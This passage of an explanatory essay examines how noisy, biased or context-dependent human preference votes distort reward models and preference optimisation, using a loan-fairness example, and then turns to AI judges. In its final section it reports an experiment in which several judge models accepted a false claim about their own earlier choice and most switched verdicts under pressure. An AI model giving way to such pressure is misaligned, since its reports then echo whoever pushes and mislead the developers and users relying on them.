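This correction makes the result less certain. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error that grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of votes that are flipped. Compared with having no flipped votes, keeping the same limit takes about twice as many votes when 15% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

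The correction assumes a known flip rate that is the same for every case and in both directions. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate that works best on data held back from training. But a single rate can't describe people who almost never waver on clear cases and often waver on close ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) includes models of this pattern, in which the error rate can approach one half near the boundary between two answers.

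Suppose the flip rate averages 15% but is 2% on clear cases and 28% on close ones. If 90% of raters really prefer one answer in a clear case, that answer gets 88% of the votes, and correcting for a 15% flip rate turns this into 105%. No scores can produce a probability above 100%, so training keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart. If 60% really prefer one answer in a close case, that answer gets 54% of the votes, and the same correction raises this only to 56%.

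Errors that favour one answer are worse. For a single pair, the correction always moves the result away from 50%, so it can never reverse a loss caused by biased errors. In the example where the split got 44% of the votes, the average flip rate is 20%. Correcting for it lowers the split's share to 40%, even though 60% of raters usually favour it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different flip rate for each case and direction, but its ideal weights require the true preference probabilities, which it acknowledges are usually unknown.

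In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a flip rate for each case from features such as the length of the answers and how strongly the model prefers one of them. To test this method, they flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset, choosing which to flip by the features of each pair. They then checked how often small language models trained on the result agreed with unflipped test labels. Agreement was 51.9% with no correction. The fixed-rate correction lowered it to 47.7%, which is worse than guessing, while their own method raised it to 70.8%.

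This is good evidence that a fixed-rate correction can do harm, but weaker evidence that the new method would work on fairness judgments. The researchers generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method uses to detect them, and they had first removed the pairs with similar quality scores, which are probably the ones on which people waver most. Xu and colleagues also assume that each rater has a true preference, which some outside influence then reverses. If a rater forms the preference while answering, there is no earlier preference to restore.

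### How much one vote can reveal

A more recent method, described in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), estimates each vote's reliability during training, from 1 for a trusted vote to 0 for one that should be reversed. Votes that match the model's predictions keep their full weight, while votes that strongly conflict with them lose weight or count for the other answer.

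They also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose someone knew the true scores of both answers, and a vote was as likely as not to have been flipped. Judging from that one vote, the lowest possible chance of being wrong about whether it was flipped is

1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

With a gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80-to-20 preference, the chance of a mistake is 20%. With a gap of 0.20, it is 45%, close to a coin toss. So an algorithm can't correct the close calls, where most wavering occurs, without more votes.

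The method's guarantees hold only if the first model already points in the right direction. If a misleading question has pushed most votes towards the baker, the first model will favour the baker, and honest votes for the split will look like errors. A sincere minority's votes could also look like errors, since no one can tell from a single vote whether the rater made a mistake or disagreed.

### Conditions nobody recorded

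Many influences on a vote are not recorded in the dataset. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with this hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. In an election that uses this rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below them. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it gets against the alternatives.

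Suppose 60% of raters are asked which answer gives fairer shares and the other 40% are asked which shows a fairer way to decide, but nobody records which question each rater saw. The first group ranks the split first, the baker second and the lottery last. The second group ranks the baker first, the lottery second and the split last.

| Answer | Votes against the split | Votes against the baker | Votes against the lottery | Average |
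|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the loan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Give the baker everything | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Hold a lottery | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The split beats both other options, yet the reward model gives the baker the highest score because the baker beats the lottery by a wide margin. If the developer had left out the lottery, the split would have scored highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can reject an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

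Shirali and colleagues extended the result to direct preference optimisation. To see how much the choice of alternatives could matter, they took 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and estimated how strongly political groups favoured each possible reply. Changing how often each reply appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions, and the top choice for 136. These figures are calculated from estimated preferences rather than actual votes, but they suggest the problem isn't limited to invented examples.

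Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this information makes 80 users one point worse off each and 20 others ten points better off each. Including it is better on average, but users would vote against it 80 to 20. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a click shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

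This isn't always a defect, since deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. They also show that if hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking usually matches the average benefit. The exact result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models have sparse data and must generalise between answers, which obscures the rule they follow.

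### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In their simplest version, it predicts an average and a standard deviation. If two answers' averages are 2 points apart and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that the answer with the higher average wins is 92%. If both standard deviations are 3, that chance falls to 68%. By fitting many overlapping comparisons, the model can learn that some answers provoke unusually mixed reactions.

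They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They calculated how much of the variation in scores was explained by the answers themselves, and attributed the rest to hidden context. The answers explained a share of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without telling the model which was which. A second version of the model, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets. Combining the data lowered the share in both versions, but 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the first and for the harmlessness data alone in the second. A developer should therefore compare datasets using the same version, and not treat any particular value as a warning sign.

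The spread can also guide training. The researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. With the second version, the share of prompts on which the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For the loan, this rule would favour the answer whose critics objected least strongly. That may be a good way to handle contested cases, but using it is another choice about what is fair.

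A wide spread doesn't show whether raters disagreed, wavered or answered different questions. Ratings with a narrow spread can still be biased, because the model can't detect a bias that affects every rater equally.

Recent work has made the predictions more flexible but has not removed this limit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution of quality and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution has the same fixed shape. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) propose collecting more information instead. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, they argue that choices between two answers aren't enough when raters differ in unrecorded ways, and that developers need preferences among three.

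Shirali and colleagues show that linking even two votes by the same anonymous person helps, because developers can then estimate how much raters differ and partly correct for it. If every type of rater judges every pair, training can in principle recover the average preference exactly, but their direct method for doing this must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They tested a version of the method with three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length, and a reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Real raters don't fall into such clear types, so a developer would first have to decide which differences between people matter.

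### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge has no loan at stake and can compare thousands of answers without getting tired. But its judgments may also depend on how the developer asks for them. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of chatbot answers. After each model chose an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer.

Nine models almost always objected to the false statement, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When the models had given only their choice, without an explanation, four became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that the models detect the switch by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves, but that conclusion doesn't fit all of them, since six still detected nearly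 every switch when they had no explanation to check.

These figures don't show that AI judges are more reliable than the people who missed 91% of their swaps, because the models still had access to both answers and their own earlier choice, while the human raters saw only one answer. Most labelling systems also wouldn't tell a judge that it had chosen an answer it hadn't.

Pressure on the judge model is a more realistic danger. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched 91.4% of the time. A developer who shows a judge model another person's opinion, or asks it to review its verdict in light of a complaint, may only be recording that person's view. Newer models may resist pressure better than those tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

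AI labels also change with less obvious features of the task. In the hate speech study by Reiter and colleagues, the share of tweets labelled offensive varied between versions of the task about 1.4 times as much for language models as for people. The share labelled hate speech varied about 1.9 times as much. These ratios are only a rough comparison, because people and models did not see the same versions. Presenting tweets in batches of six raised the share labelled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so no single adjustment would suit every model.

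Asking a model judge how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. The request itself raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues say that confidence can't replace testing several versions of the task, although their figures are more favourable to it than this suggests. Stated confidence differed from the rate of agreement with another version of the task by only 5 to 6 points on average, compared with 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual person. So confidence may be a fair guide to how often a model will give the same answer on another version, but it is a poor guide to whether people would agree with the model.

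Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable versions of the task on the same items, and repeating the comparison for each model being considered. For fairness judgments, the developer should also have people judge a sample of the same cases, because a model that always favours the baker could pass every test of stability.
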